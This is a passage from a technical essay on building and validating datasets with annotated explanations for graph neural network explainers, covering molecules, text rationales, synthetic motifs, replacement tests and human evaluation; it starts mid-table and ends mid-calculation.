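| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| CAM | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

CAM and GNNExplainer had the highest F1 scores for agreement with people, but they were by far the least faithful. Deleting the words they marked made no difference to the prediction. On a second model, APPNP, they also had the worst sufficiency and again the highest F1. On GIN, all the explainers were about equally faithful, so this pattern did not appear.

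Most of the F1 scores in the table are close to what random marking would give, and only CAM's is clearly better. The annotators marked 165 words per review on average, about a third of the nodes, so marking a random third of the words would give a macro-F1 of about 0.50 and an area of about 0.33.

Grad-CAM has the best area but the worst F1, and its area is 0.67 on all four GNNs. A mask that gives every word the same score would get $(1+0.33)/2\approx0.67$ if a straight line joins the two ends of its curve. Grad-CAM's area may therefore come from masks with almost no information.

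Rathee and colleagues concede that either the model or the explainer can cause a poor match with human judgement, and that the score can't distinguish between the two causes.

### Are the marked passages good explanations?

The words that people mark can themselves go through the deletion tests. BAGEL compares explainers with the passages but doesn't test the passages themselves.

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), Carton, Rathore and Tan tested human rationales on language models. Across a range of datasets and models, they found that these rationales do not necessarily do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This paper is the original source of the claim that human rationales often fail the automatic tests, but that claim is stronger than what the paper found.

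There are several possible reasons, with different consequences for an annotated dataset. The model may rely on other words, but the passages are then still a good record of why a person would call the review negative. The text may be redundant, like the molecule with two nitro groups, because a negative review usually contains more than one complaint. Or the passages may include words that contribute nothing, because people mark whole phrases.

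The scores also depend on what the model predicts for an empty text. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 there, almost any words will seem sufficient for a positive review, and almost none for a negative one. Carton and colleagues proposed corrected scores that allow for each model's baseline. They also proposed curves that show how the prediction changes as more of the rationale is removed, which help reveal irrelevant and redundant words.

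A low score means that a dataset of human rationales can't serve as the reference for faithfulness without a separate test of each model, but it doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong.

### Graphs that nobody can read

Social, citation and transaction graphs have no comparable source of annotations. Rathee and colleagues attribute this to the abstract nature of the graphs. A chemist knows what a nitro group does and a reader knows what "boring" means, but nobody has learned to recognise what makes 40 connected accounts fraudulent. *B-XAIC Dataset* likewise lists datasets about credit, reoffending and payment defaults among those where explanations are unavailable or impossible to define.

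One reason real data can fail to supply the true explanation is that the person who assigned the label often didn't use the graph. In a citation network, each paper's label is its subject. Someone deciding whether a paper is about databases would read it and would be unlikely to consult the list of works that cite it. A fraud investigator may have relied on a phone call from the victim. A borrower may have defaulted on a loan because of an illness that the data doesn't record. In such cases the graph contains only features that correlate with the label, and even a careful annotator couldn't mark any part of it as the reason.

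The edges that Rathee and colleagues added to citation networks before retraining are a partial substitute. On the Cora network, they gave each misclassified node ten extra edges, after which a GCN classified 79 of 88 such nodes correctly. The 20 nodes that GNNExplainer ranked highest included 84% of the added neighbours, compared with 46% for plain gradients. On a second network, CiteSeer, the figures were 94% and 8%. GNNExplainer was the least faithful method on the film reviews but the best here. However, the added edges don't provide annotated explanations for predictions that the model already got right.

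### What annotation costs

When a rule determines the annotations, the work lies in writing the rule. A program can then annotate all 2.5 million molecules in ChEMBL as easily as a thousand. B-XAIC includes only 50,000 because most models had stopped improving by that point and the slower explainers would have needed too much computation on a larger set. However, its PAINS task depends on 480 patterns that specialists first had to compile.

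True explanations are much more expensive to obtain for measured properties. Rao and colleagues say that finding the true substructures takes costly laboratory experiments and subjective expert judgement. To show that a nitro group makes a particular compound mutagenic, a laboratory would have to make a version without it and repeat the test, and the result would cover only that group in that compound. Activity cliffs are attractive because they reuse existing measurements, but they are available only where chemists happened to make both compounds in a pair.

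The time needed for human marking grows in proportion to the amount of data. If a reader needs five minutes for a film review, marking 2,000 of them takes about 170 hours, and adding a second reader to check agreement doubles that. A chemist who spent two minutes on each of B-XAIC's molecules would need about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, and chemists are harder to hire than readers. For a transaction graph, even a well-paid investigator might only be able to guess, because evidence such as the phone call is missing from the data.

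## How should a dataset with annotated explanations be built?

A dataset can contain both rule-generated and human-annotated explanations if its makers keep the two kinds separate and control what else in the graphs predicts the label. Published datasets, including some from image research, already show how to do much of this.

### Precedents from images

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a test for models that answer questions about pictures. Each of their 10,000 computer-generated pictures shows 3 to 10 simple objects of varying shape, size, material and colour, placed at random on a plain grey surface. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" has a short program that filters the objects step by step. Running the program gives both the answer and the objects that led to it, so the annotation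 takes no extra work. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions with one relevant object each, and 100,000 complex ones.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) has 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Every complete bird has five easily named parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Removing one therefore never produces a valid bird of another species.

Some of these features work just as well in graphs, but others don't.

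| Feature of the images | Counterpart in graphs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A program returns the answer and the relevant objects | A pattern search returns the label and the matching nodes and edges | Yes |
| Irrelevant objects lie close to relevant ones | Near-copies of the motif | Yes |
| Objects are in random places | Motifs at varying distances from the node to be classified | Yes |
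| People can name the parts | Chemical groups or words | Only in some fields |
| The background carries no information | A random base graph | Partly, because base nodes exchange messages with the motif |
| Removing a part never gives another class | Motifs that don't contain each other | Only by design |

Random placement matters because a method that always points to the centre of a photograph does well on ordinary image tests, as Arras and colleagues note. PageRank had the same advantage on planted houses. BA-2Motifs violates the last principle in the table because deleting one edge from a house can turn it into a five-node cycle, which is the motif of the other class.

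### Fix the rule, then choose the graphs

Before collecting or generating any graphs, the dataset's makers should write the label rule as a program that returns both the label and the parts of the input that determine it. CLEVR-XAI, ShapeGGen and B-XAIC all work this way.

Even when a program generates the annotations, researchers must decide which objects count as relevant. For one complex question, Arras and colleagues' program finds the shiny objects, picks out the sphere among them, and then finds the other objects of the same size. The annotation could be the sphere alone, the sphere and the three objects of its size, or those four and a large shiny cylinder that the program found but then discarded. Arras and colleagues saw no single correct definition, so they published all three versions. One of their scores is the share of an explanation's total importance that falls inside the annotated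 objects. Adding objects to the annotation can raise this score but never lower it, so results are comparable only if researchers say which version they used.

The makers should also check whether the rule has a simpler equivalent. In a connected graph, the number of independent rings is the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus one. Naphthalene has 10 carbon atoms and 11 bonds between them, so it has two rings. A GNN that adds up its node vectors could count rings without locating any of them, by giving each atom a value of half its number of bonds, minus one, and then adding one to the total. A model could use this method to solve B-XAIC's task of finding molecules with more than four rings perfectly, without relying on the annotated atoms more than on the others.

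The next step is to choose graphs whose parts the intended users recognise. Molecules and sentences have such parts, and FunnyBirds shows that invented data can have them too. For other graphs, this step is mostly a proposal. Before building the full dataset, the makers could show intended users drawings of a few dozen graphs and ask them to name what they see. The makers should also store each node's position in the drawing, so that everyone who later judges an explanation sees the same picture.

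### Close off the shortcuts

Published datasets only partly support this step. In the Grid dataset, where positive graphs contain a 3×3 grid, Longa and colleagues balanced the number of nodes so that a model can't predict the label from size. Negative graphs have 15 to 30 nodes, and positive graphs have 6 to 21 plus the nine in the grid, which gives the same range.

The model can still use the number of edges to tell the classes apart. If the base graphs are trees, a negative graph with $n$ nodes has $n-1$ edges, while a positive graph of the same size has $n+3$ because the grid's twelve edges form several loops. This would produce the gap in average degree that Fontanesi and colleagues found in BA2grid, which has the same two classes.

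Adding a distractor, a shape similar to the grid, to the negative graphs can close this gap. Suppose the grid's nodes are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row, and the edges 1–2 and 8–9 are replaced with 1–8 and 2–9. The new shape still has nine nodes and twelve edges, and every node keeps its number of neighbours, but it isn't a grid. If the makers attach this shape to every negative graph, and generate the base graphs for both classes in the same way, node counts and degrees no longer predict the label. The distractor also contains squares, so a single square no longer identifies the positive class. A six-edge loop around two adjacent squares still does, since the distractor has no loop of that length. The makers would need several different distractors to make the whole grid necessary for identifying the positive class.

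The randomly coloured houses in House-Color, another of Longa and colleagues' datasets, already serve as distractors. Near-copies with matched degrees are a proposal.

Node features alone can also be enough to predict the label. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Su, Duta and colleagues, 2024) studies hypergraphs, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. On many real hypergraphs, a model that ignored the connections performed competitively, and the explanations usually contained only the node being classified. Su and colleagues therefore built four synthetic datasets in which the label depends on the structure. Makers of ordinary graph datasets should run a similar check before release by training one simple model on the node features alone and another on the counts of nodes, edges and neighbours. If either model predicts the label well, the dataset needs more balancing, unless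 the rule itself is about features or counts.

### Vary the size and number of explanations

When every explanation in a dataset has the same size, evaluations can end up relying on that size. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, point out that researchers often cut an explainer's output to the known size of the motif, which nobody would know in practice. The cutoff has a large effect. For the top nodes of houses in BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer found 65% of the annotated edges when it could keep six edges and 98% when it could keep 20. With six edges, 66% of these explanations also no longer led the model to its original prediction.

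A dataset should mix explanations of different sizes, so that no single cut-off suits them all. Explanations in real molecules already vary in size to some extent. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, the PAINS patterns cover about 34% of a molecule's atoms on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues varied size between synthetic datasets, with triangles in one and houses in another. Mixing both shapes in one dataset is a small extension, but each size must be equally common in every class, or size becomes another shortcut.

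The number of valid explanations should also vary from graph to graph. Agarwal and colleagues' library also includes a set of 1,125 molecules, which are labelled positive if they contain both an unbranched alkane and a carbonyl. Any pairing of one such alkane with one carbonyl is a valid explanation, so a molecule with two of these alkanes and three carbonyls has six valid explanations.

### Decide what to annotate when something is missing

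There are two published ways to annotate a label that depends on something being absent from the graph. B-XAIC mostly leaves the annotation empty, while Longa and colleagues mark everything a model would have to check.

Their Infection dataset shows the problem with marking everything. A healthy node's label depends on whether an infected node can reach it in one or two steps. If one can, any such path is a valid explanation, and it has at most three nodes. If none can, the annotation is the union of all paths of up to two steps that lead to the node. Nodes have about four incoming edges on average, so this can easily be 20 nodes. The models have two layers, so the annotation covers every node they can use, and an explainer can only be wrong by marking a node that can't affect the prediction.

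An empty annotation therefore seems the better default for scoring. But it loses information, because an explanation that marks the checked region is also reasonable, and a person may want to see it. The dataset could record that the label depends on an absence, which pattern is missing, and where the pattern could have been. Researchers could then use either convention and report these graphs separately from those with something to mark.

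### Record nodes, edges and features directly

Different explainers mark different things, so a dataset needs an annotation for each. ShapeGGen already records all three, and B-XAIC records atoms and bonds.

The program that plants or finds a motif has access to its exact edges and should record them. Deriving the edges from the nodes instead can add wrong ones. ShapeGGen, for example, marks an edge as part of the explanation whenever each of its ends is either in a nearby motif or the node being classified. This includes any edge that happens to connect two house motifs, although it belongs to neither.

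An annotation needs to show which nodes each important feature matters for. In House-Color, for example, colour matters in the house that determines the label but not in the base graph. An annotation that listed colour as important for the whole graph would miss this difference. One proposal is to record pairs of nodes and features, which takes little extra work when a program makes the labels.

### List every minimal explanation

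Many graphs contain more than one complete reason for their label. Call a part of a graph sufficient if every graph that contains it has the same label under the rule, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. The annotation should be the list of all minimal sufficient parts. If $\mathcal{A}(G)$ is this list and $E$ is what the explainer marked, the best-match score that Agarwal and colleagues use is

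$$\text{score}(E)=\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}(G)}\frac{|E\cap A|}{|E\cup A|}$$

For example, 1,3-dinitrobenzene has a ring of six carbon atoms and two nitro groups of three atoms each (again leaving out the hydrogens). Suppose the rule is that any molecule with a nitro group is positive. Either group is then sufficient, so the list has two entries, one for each group. The alternative is a single annotation with all six atoms from the two nitro groups.

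| Marked atoms | Score against the union | Score against the list |
|---|---|---|
| One nitro group | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Both nitro groups | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Two atoms of one group and one of the other | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One nitro group and three ring carbons | 0.33 | 0.5 |

When a molecule has two nitro groups, scoring against their union gives one complete group the same score as three atoms split between both groups. Comparing against each listed explanation and keeping the best score distinguishes these cases, but marking the second nitro group then lowers the score as much as marking three irrelevant carbons. One solution is to also accept any combination of listed explanations, so that marking one group or both scores 1.0. Researchers who prefer smaller explanations can report size separately.

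The problem also affects scores that don't use a cut-off. B-XAIC labels the atoms in each pattern it detects, so a molecule with two chlorine atoms presumably has both in one annotation, although either one alone would make it positive in the halogen task. An explainer that gives one chlorine an importance of 1 and every other atom 0 would then have an AUROC of only 0.75.

Lists can get long when a label depends on a count. If a molecule is positive when it has at least five rings, a molecule with eight rings contains 56 different sets of five. The dataset can store the eight rings and the number required, and a program can produce the combinations when needed. If a label depends on the absence of a pattern, the list is empty, because adding that pattern to any part of the molecule would change the label. This is another reason to prefer an empty annotation for these labels.

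The definition refers to the rule, but a model may be able to predict the label from less, such as the triangle in BA-2Motifs. The distractors are meant to narrow this gap. Himmelhuber and colleagues propose instead trying several candidate motifs around a node, measuring how accurately and confidently the GNN predicts from each, and annotating the best. In their experiments, triangles and squares often worked about as well as the whole house. However, their search finds what is enough for one trained model, so it describes that model's evidence and would have to be repeated for every new model. It also keeps only the best candidate, even if several are sufficient, and tests the model on fragments unlike its training graphs.

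The union is the correct target when the user needs to know everything that supports the label. For example, a chemist who wants to make a harmless version of 1,3-dinitrobenzene has to deal with both nitro groups, so an explanation that shows only one is incomplete. The union is also correct when each group adds to a measured quantity, such as potency. A dataset that stores the list of explanations can still serve these users, since anyone can compute the union from the list. Recovering the list from the union isn't possible without knowing where one explanation ends and the next begins.

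### Ask people a narrow question

The dataset also needs human annotations, because a list made by a rule doesn't record what people would mark. Datasets such as BAGEL provide these annotations for text, but a full protocol for graphs is only a proposal.

1. **Choose annotators who resemble the users.** For molecules, this means chemists, with their field and experience recorded. Schuff and colleagues' argument that quality can only be judged within a group of similar users also applies to annotations.
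2. **Ask for one specific thing.** According to *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), the human explanations in VQA-X, a dataset of questions about photographs, range from simple descriptions of the image to detailed reasoning. To avoid such a mixture, the instruction could be "Mark the smallest part that would be enough for you to give this label." Annotators should then say whether a different part would also be enough, and repeat this until they find no more. They also need the options "the reason is something missing" and "I can't tell".
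3. **Use several annotators for each graph.** Five chemists who spend two minutes on each of 200 molecules need about 33 hours in total, so a well-studied subset is affordable even when annotating the whole dataset is not.
4. **Keep them blind.** They should not see any explainer's output, the model's prediction or one another's marks. A highlighted ring would draw attention to the ring, and the annotation would then favour the explainer that highlighted it.
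5. **Report agreement corrected for chance.** Raw agreement is misleading because most atoms are usually unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha does so for any number.
6. **Keep the disagreement.** The dataset should contain every annotator's marks, not just a majority vote.

Redundancy also complicates the agreement statistic. Cohen's kappa is

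$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of atoms on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose one chemist marks the left nitro group in 1,3-dinitrobenzene and another marks the right one. They agree only on the six ring atoms out of twelve, so $p_o=0.5$. Each marked a quarter of the atoms, so $p_e=0.25^2+0.75^2=0.625$ and $\kappa=-0.33$. This looks like strong disagreement, although both chemists gave the same reason. If each had listed all the alternatives, as in step 2, their lists would match. Agreement should therefore be computed on the lists, by pairing each person's explanations with the most similar ones from the other.

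A majority vote can be even worse. If a third chemist marks the ring, no atom has two votes, so the combined annotation is empty. The individual marks would show that two of the three blamed a nitro group.

### Store the rule and the human rationale separately

The label rule and the human rationale may mark the same atoms, but they are different kinds of evidence. The record for 1,3-dinitrobenzene could look like this.

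| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Label and its source | Positive, assigned by the rule |
| Label rule | Contains at least one nitro group |
| Minimal explanations | Left nitro group; right nitro group (each with atoms, bonds and features) |
| Missing pattern | None |
| Known shortcuts | Carbon rings are more common among positives |
| Human rationales | Chemist A: either nitro group. Chemist B: left nitro group. Chemist C: ring |

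With separate fields for the rule and the chemists' rationales, a researcher could see that an explainer that marks the ring fails against the rule but matches one chemist. A single combined field would hide this difference. For a measured property, such as real mutagenicity, the rule field should stay empty, because copying the chemists' rationale into it would present an opinion as the true cause. The model's evidence belongs in neither field, since it can differ between two models trained on the same data.

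CLEVR-X, another dataset that *The Illusion of Competence* describes, gives several structured explanations in words for each pair of image and question. They are all generated from the description of the scene, so they are accurate by construction. A graph dataset could likewise use the rule field to turn each entry in the list into a sentence such as "positive because of the nitro group on the left". This may help, because people in Armgaan and colleagues' survey preferred text to drawings. But the sentence would still describe the rule, so it should not count as a human rationale.

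### Build a graded set of tasks

With this procedure, it is hard to make a dataset both controlled and realistic. Arras and colleagues chose synthetic pictures because a model can use the background in real photographs, and nobody can guarantee that it doesn't. Controlling how the data is made rules this out, but also removes the irregular structure, noise and unknown causes that make real data hard. The distractor for the 3×3 grid is easy to attach to a random graph, but an equivalent change to a molecule may produce one that can't exist.

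No single dataset can avoid this, so a graded set of tasks is a better goal than one benchmark.

| Level | Graphs | Labels | Main reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generated, with distractors | Made by a rule | List of minimal explanations |
| 2 | Real | Made by a rule | List of minimal explanations, with human rationales for a subset |
| 3 | Real | Measured | Human rationales and any experimental evidence |

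B-XAIC and the datasets of Rao and colleagues already arrange molecular tasks by difficulty. The levels here differ mainly in how much is known about the label, which makes failures easier to interpret. If an explainer does well at level 1 and badly at level 2, and the models have been shown to use the annotated parts at both levels, the explainer probably struggles with real structure. A failure at level 3 alone could come from the explainer, the model or the chemists. A single average over all levels would lose this information.

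Level 2 could also include graphs other than molecules. Researchers could take a real payment network and label an account positive if money leaves it and returns through exactly two other accounts. This would keep the real pattern of connections, and an investigator could recognise the loop. The dataset would test whether an explainer can find a known reason in a real payment network, though it would not show what makes real accounts fraudulent.

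Building several levels takes more work than building a single benchmark, and most users may care only about level 3. But level 3 can't show whether a mismatch is the explainer's fault, and the lower levels add little work because programs write their annotations. A more serious concern is that developers will tune explainers to the published tasks, as happened with the question-answering leaderboard that Schuff and colleagues studied. The dataset's makers can generate new graphs with new motifs for each round of testing at level 1, but at level 3 they would have to keep some of the human annotations private.

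## How can the annotations be validated?

Validating an annotation means checking that the annotated part determines the label under the rule, that a trained model relies on it, and that people recognise it as a reason for the label. Any of these claims can be true when the others are false, as with the nitro group and the ring in 4-nitroaniline.

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes a similar distinction in its online catalogue of evaluation methods. It treats an explanation's agreement with the reason built into generated data as evidence about the model, and its agreement with human annotations as plausibility. Both comparisons depend on the assumption that a model with accurate predictions follows the intended reasoning. The dataset's makers would have to test this assumption.

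### Does the annotation match the rule?

When a rule assigns the labels, a program can edit graphs and apply the rule again. Three checks cover the list of minimal explanations:

1. Attach a listed explanation to negative graphs. All of them should become positive.
2. Take one element at a time away from a listed explanation. What is left should no longer be enough for the label.
3. Destroy every listed explanation in a positive graph. If the label stays positive, the list is incomplete.

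For 1,3-dinitrobenzene, the last check would expose a list that contained only the left nitro group.

Someone other than the original rule's author should write the version used in these checks, because a bug shared by the labels and the annotations would otherwise go unnoticed. Small differences in wording also matter. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) had to loosen the standard definitions of some chemical patterns for *WOMBAT*, a benchmark of hand-built GNNs, so that a GNN could apply them. The standard and loosened definitions rarely disagreed, except on three of the 14 patterns.

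A measured property has no rule to run, so only new laboratory experiments can test this claim.

### Does the trained model use it?

Deleting the annotated part of a graph leaves a fragment unlike the training data. A better test is to replace that part with a plausible one of the same size, then make the same edit elsewhere in the graph for comparison.

An example molecule has a carbon ring with a nitro group at one end and an isopropyl group (three carbon atoms) at the other. The nitro edit replaces the nitro group with a carboxyl group (COOH), which makes the correct label negative. The control edit replaces the isopropyl group with a carboxyl group and leaves the label positive. With hydrogens left out, each group is a central atom with two others attached, so neither edit changes the number of atoms or the shape of the graph. Both edits produce real compounds.

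Suppose a model predicts "positive" for 200 such molecules. The nitro edit flips 188 of these predictions (94%), and the control edit flips 14 (7%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 90–97% and 4–11%, so chance can't explain the difference. The model depends on something in the nitro group for most of these molecules.

If the control edit had flipped 150 predictions (75%), the 94% would be weak evidence. The model might treat a carboxyl group as a sign of a negative molecule, rely on the isopropyl group, or change its answer after almost any edit. Repeating the test with other replacement groups would help distinguish these possibilities.

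A low figure after the nitro edit would mean that the model's prediction doesn't depend on that nitro group. The model may be using a shortcut, or the molecule may have a second nitro group. To rule out the second possibility, the edit has to replace every listed explanation in the graph.

Even a clear result doesn't show that the model uses the whole annotated part. Replacing a nitro group with a carboxyl group keeps the two oxygens and mainly exchanges the nitrogen for a carbon. Replacing it with a dimethylamino group, a nitrogen with two carbons, keeps the nitrogen and removes the oxygens. If each replacement on its own flips the predictions, they depend on the nitrogen and at least one of the oxygens.

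The distractor described earlier makes the same test possible on generated graphs. Swapping two edges turns the 3×3 grid into the distractor. The control edit swaps two edges in the base graph, chosen so that the graph stays connected and gains no loops.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, ran a rougher version of this comparison. They separately reduced the weights of the annotated edges and of all other edges, and measured a GCN's accuracy. On MUTAG, accuracy could stay high when the annotated edges had small weights and the others had large ones, so the model may have used the rest of the graph. But few edges in MUTAG are annotated, so reducing their weights changes the graph much less than reducing the weights of all the others. Only a control that reduces the same number of unannotated edges would account for this difference.

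Reduced edge weights are also outside the training distribution of a model trained without them. In BA-2Motifs, giving the motif's edges a weight of 0.9 and the rest 0.3 caused the GCN to misclassify a graph it had previously classified correctly. This is a reason to prefer replacement, which leaves every edge either present or absent.

### Why test more than one trained model?

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Two seeds can produce equally accurate models that use different evidence, an instance of what statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe an image network that reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge of the picture, although the dataset was designed so that the central objects were also part of the evidence. DFKI's catalogue repeats the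 advice to evaluate only explanations of correct and confident predictions, which removes some bad cases but would not exclude a model like this one.

Chen and colleagues point out that earlier studies often trained one GNN and reran only the explainer. They trained both from scratch under ten seeds. PGExplainer's overlap with the annotation (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) averaged 0.67 on BA-2Motifs with a spread of 0.33, and 0.53 on MUTAG with a spread of 0.27. With spreads this large, the same explainer can look excellent in one run and worse than chance in another.

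The spread also makes improvements hard to confirm. Chen and colleagues' own method raised PGExplainer's average on BA-2Motifs from 0.67 to 0.76. If the spread is a standard deviation, the original average has a standard error of about 0.10, so the gain on this dataset could be due to chance.

The published code of Faber and colleagues repeats the whole experiment ten times by default. But when the GNN and the explainer both change between repetitions, researchers can't tell which one caused the variation. They could separate the two effects by training ten GNNs, running the replacement test on each, and then running the explainer several times on each GNN.

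Researchers should also report every model's result. Suppose the nitro edit flips 94% of predictions in each of nine models but only 20% in the tenth. The average is 87%, which hides how little the tenth model relies on the annotated atoms. Explanation accuracy means little for that model, so they should leave it out of that comparison or report it separately. A dataset's makers could also publish the models that passed, so that users don't have to test their own.

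### Models whose evidence is known in advance

The replacement test shows what evidence a trained model uses. Researchers can also build a model whose evidence they know in advance, then check explainers and scores against that evidence.

**Restricted inputs.** If a GNN gets the same placeholder for every element and bond type, it can't tell a nitro group from an isopropyl group, so any success at predicting the label has to come from the shape of the molecule. An explainer that compares this model's inputs and marks nitro groups as different from isopropyl groups is certainly wrong. The placeholders have to cover every atom and bond in every molecule, because using them only in nitro groups would reveal the label.

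The restriction must also apply to the whole model. Self-explainable GNNs restrict only the classifier, so the extractors studied by Azzolin and colleagues could pass the answer to the classifier through a green or violet node.

Researchers could also use restricted inputs to test fidelity scores on models that rely on a shortcut, as proposed earlier. They would still not know which of the remaining features the model uses.

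Setting every weight by hand removes that uncertainty. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) did this for four small networks that process sequences, and all five explanation methods it tested made errors on them. *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (Monti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2024) used classifiers with fixed, known logic on synthetic graphs. Nerini et al. extended this approach to edges and found that explainers often marked unimportant edges as important.

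Matuszek and colleagues built 14 such GNNs for real molecules, each of which detects one chemical pattern. The message from atom $i$ to atom $j$ is a product of three terms:

$$m_{ij}=\text{ReLU}(x_i^{\top}W_{\text{from}})\odot\text{ReLU}(x_j^{\top}W_{\text{to}})\odot\text{ReLU}(e_{ij}^{\top}W_e)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe the atoms, $e_{ij}$ describes the bond, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The product is zero if any term is zero, so it works like a logical "and". To detect a carbonyl group, for example, one could choose weights that let a message through only if it goes from an oxygen to a carbon over a double bond. More layers detect larger patterns, and the readout checks whether any atom has received all the messages the pattern requires.

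The models made no errors on millions of molecules, including more than five million without the pattern for each model. But two of the explainers, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, were mostly no better than random marking. With one readout, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns. With another readout that gave the same classifications, it did so for only one pattern.

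Matuszek and colleagues could also trace why Integrated Gradients failed. Partway along the path from the blank input to the real one, an irrelevant atom can raise the model's internal values near the point where the prediction changes. It then receives importance even though it doesn't affect the final prediction. Adding redundant messages between neighbours made this much worse in one model without changing its predictions.

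The annotation still involves choosing how to treat a pattern that occurs more than once. Matuszek and colleagues mark every occurrence. With one of the readouts, gradients reach only one occurrence, so a gradient method that marks it completely loses points for missing the others. If the annotation instead listed the minimal explanations, marking that one occurrence would count as correct.

Matuszek and colleagues stress that these models don't show how often explainers fail on trained GNNs. The difference may be large. For molecules with nothing to mark, Integrated Gradients always passed the outlier test on the hand-set models, but passed only 39% of the time on a trained GIN in B-XAIC. The 14 patterns also include no rings, because ordinary message passing can't detect certain rings. PGExplainer relies on the final node vectors, many of which are zero in these models, so its poor results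 may partly reflect the models' unusual design.

Matuszek and colleagues therefore advise against using the benchmark to rank explainers. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that their own test can disprove, but not prove, that a method is faithful for every model of that kind. Hand-set models also can't show whether a trained model uses a dataset's annotations, but they can be used to check the replacement test itself. If a model is built to detect nitro groups, its prediction should flip after every nitro edit and never after a control edit.

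### Baselines that should do badly

A benchmark can still be too easy or reward the wrong thing when its annotations are correct. Simple baselines help to detect this.

| Baseline | What it marks | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random parts, as large as the explanations being tested | It comes close to the best explainers | The score can't separate good explanations from bad ones |
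| Inverted | Everything outside the annotation first | It does not come last | The model ignores the annotation, or the score is faulty |
| Nearest neighbour | The nodes closest to the one being classified | It matches the best explainers | The annotation's position gives it away |

The random baseline matters most when annotations are large or simple. Agarwal and colleagues warn that in some existing datasets, marking a random node or edge is enough to recover the annotation.

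Explanation accuracy is measured against the annotation, so the inverted baseline always comes last on it. The baseline is more useful for testing scores that don't use the annotation, such as fidelity. *GInX-Eval* reports that this baseline had by far the best fidelity on a set of digit graphs, while random marking came first on BA-2Motifs. Fragments unlike the training data may have distorted the fidelity scores, or the models may not have used the annotated edges. A replacement test on the same models could help to distinguish between these two possibilities.

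A nearest-neighbour baseline never runs the model, so if it scores best on a benchmark, a high score there can't show that an explainer found the evidence the model used. Personalized PageRank, which Amara and colleagues found best on planted motifs, is one such baseline. When the label belongs to the whole graph, there is no target node to start from, so the best-connected nodes are a reasonable substitute.

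Validation should also compare the annotation with trivial alternatives, because an annotation that does no better than the target node alone is a poor standard for explainers. Himmelhuber and colleagues compared the annotated house in BA-Shapes with the target node alone and with everything the GNN could reach. The house did not consistently have lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty, than these alternatives.

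### Do people recognise it as a reason?

The most direct check is to ask annotators who had no part in making the dataset to mark a sample of graphs under the protocol described earlier. Their agreement with one another sets a realistic target for the dataset's annotations. If two chemists' markings typically have an overlap of 0.80, and the dataset's annotation has an overlap of 0.78 with each of theirs, it matches them about as well as another chemist's would. An overlap of 0.40 would mean that the annotation isn't what chemists would mark, even if it is correct under the rule.

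People may also accept a reason that they wouldn't have marked themselves, and blind ratings can measure this. Raters see several copies of the same graph in random order, without knowing where the markings came from. The copies separately show the annotation, explainers' outputs, a near-copy of the motif, and a random piece of the same size. The random piece should be connected, or raters may prefer the annotation just because it is in one piece.

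The choice of raters affects the result. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) reviews how researchers test the metrics used to score automatic text summaries. It finds that "expert" annotators are usually people with experience in summarisation or language processing, and argues for involving the people who write and read summaries. The same mistake with graphs would be to let machine-learning researchers judge molecules. Convenient raters are tempting because they can be fast. The paper describes a project that collected 7,000 annotations in one day through crowdsourcing, while three students needed about ten days for 4,200.

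A prediction task measures what people learn from an explanation. Participants first study 20 molecules with the model's predictions, and half of the participants also see explanations. Everyone then predicts the model's output for 20 new molecules without seeing explanations. If explanations were visible at this stage, they might reveal the answer to participants who had learned nothing about the model.

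If the group without explanations gets 12 of the 20 right on average and the other group gets 16, the explanations helped people predict the model's outputs. To test an annotation instead of an explainer, researchers can show the annotated part as the explanation, using a model that passed the replacement test. The new molecules should include some that the model gets wrong, because otherwise a chemist could do well by giving the correct labels without knowing anything about the model.

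Ratings and performance can differ because people rate an explanation against their own expectations, while the task tests it against the model's behaviour. If a model relies on the ring, chemists may still give high ratings to explanations that mark the nitro group. They will then wrongly predict "positive" for a molecule with a nitro group and no ring. Explanations that mark the ring may get low ratings but lead to better predictions.

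The purpose of an explanation matters as well. Dai and colleagues mention news summaries written as bullet points, which annotators rate as incoherent although they may be good enough for a news website. Measuring participants' performance also has a limitation, because if they can already predict the model well, even an excellent explanation won't improve their results.

### Testing a metric against people

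Researchers can test whether an automatic score agrees with people's ratings of the explanations. They run several explainers on the same graphs, average the score and the human ratings separately for each explainer, and use a rank correlation to compare the two resulting rankings. Dai and colleagues call this a system-level comparison. The following invented example uses fidelity as the score.

| Explainer | Rank by fidelity | Rank by people | Difference squared |
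|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18. With $n=5$ explainers, the Spearman correlation is

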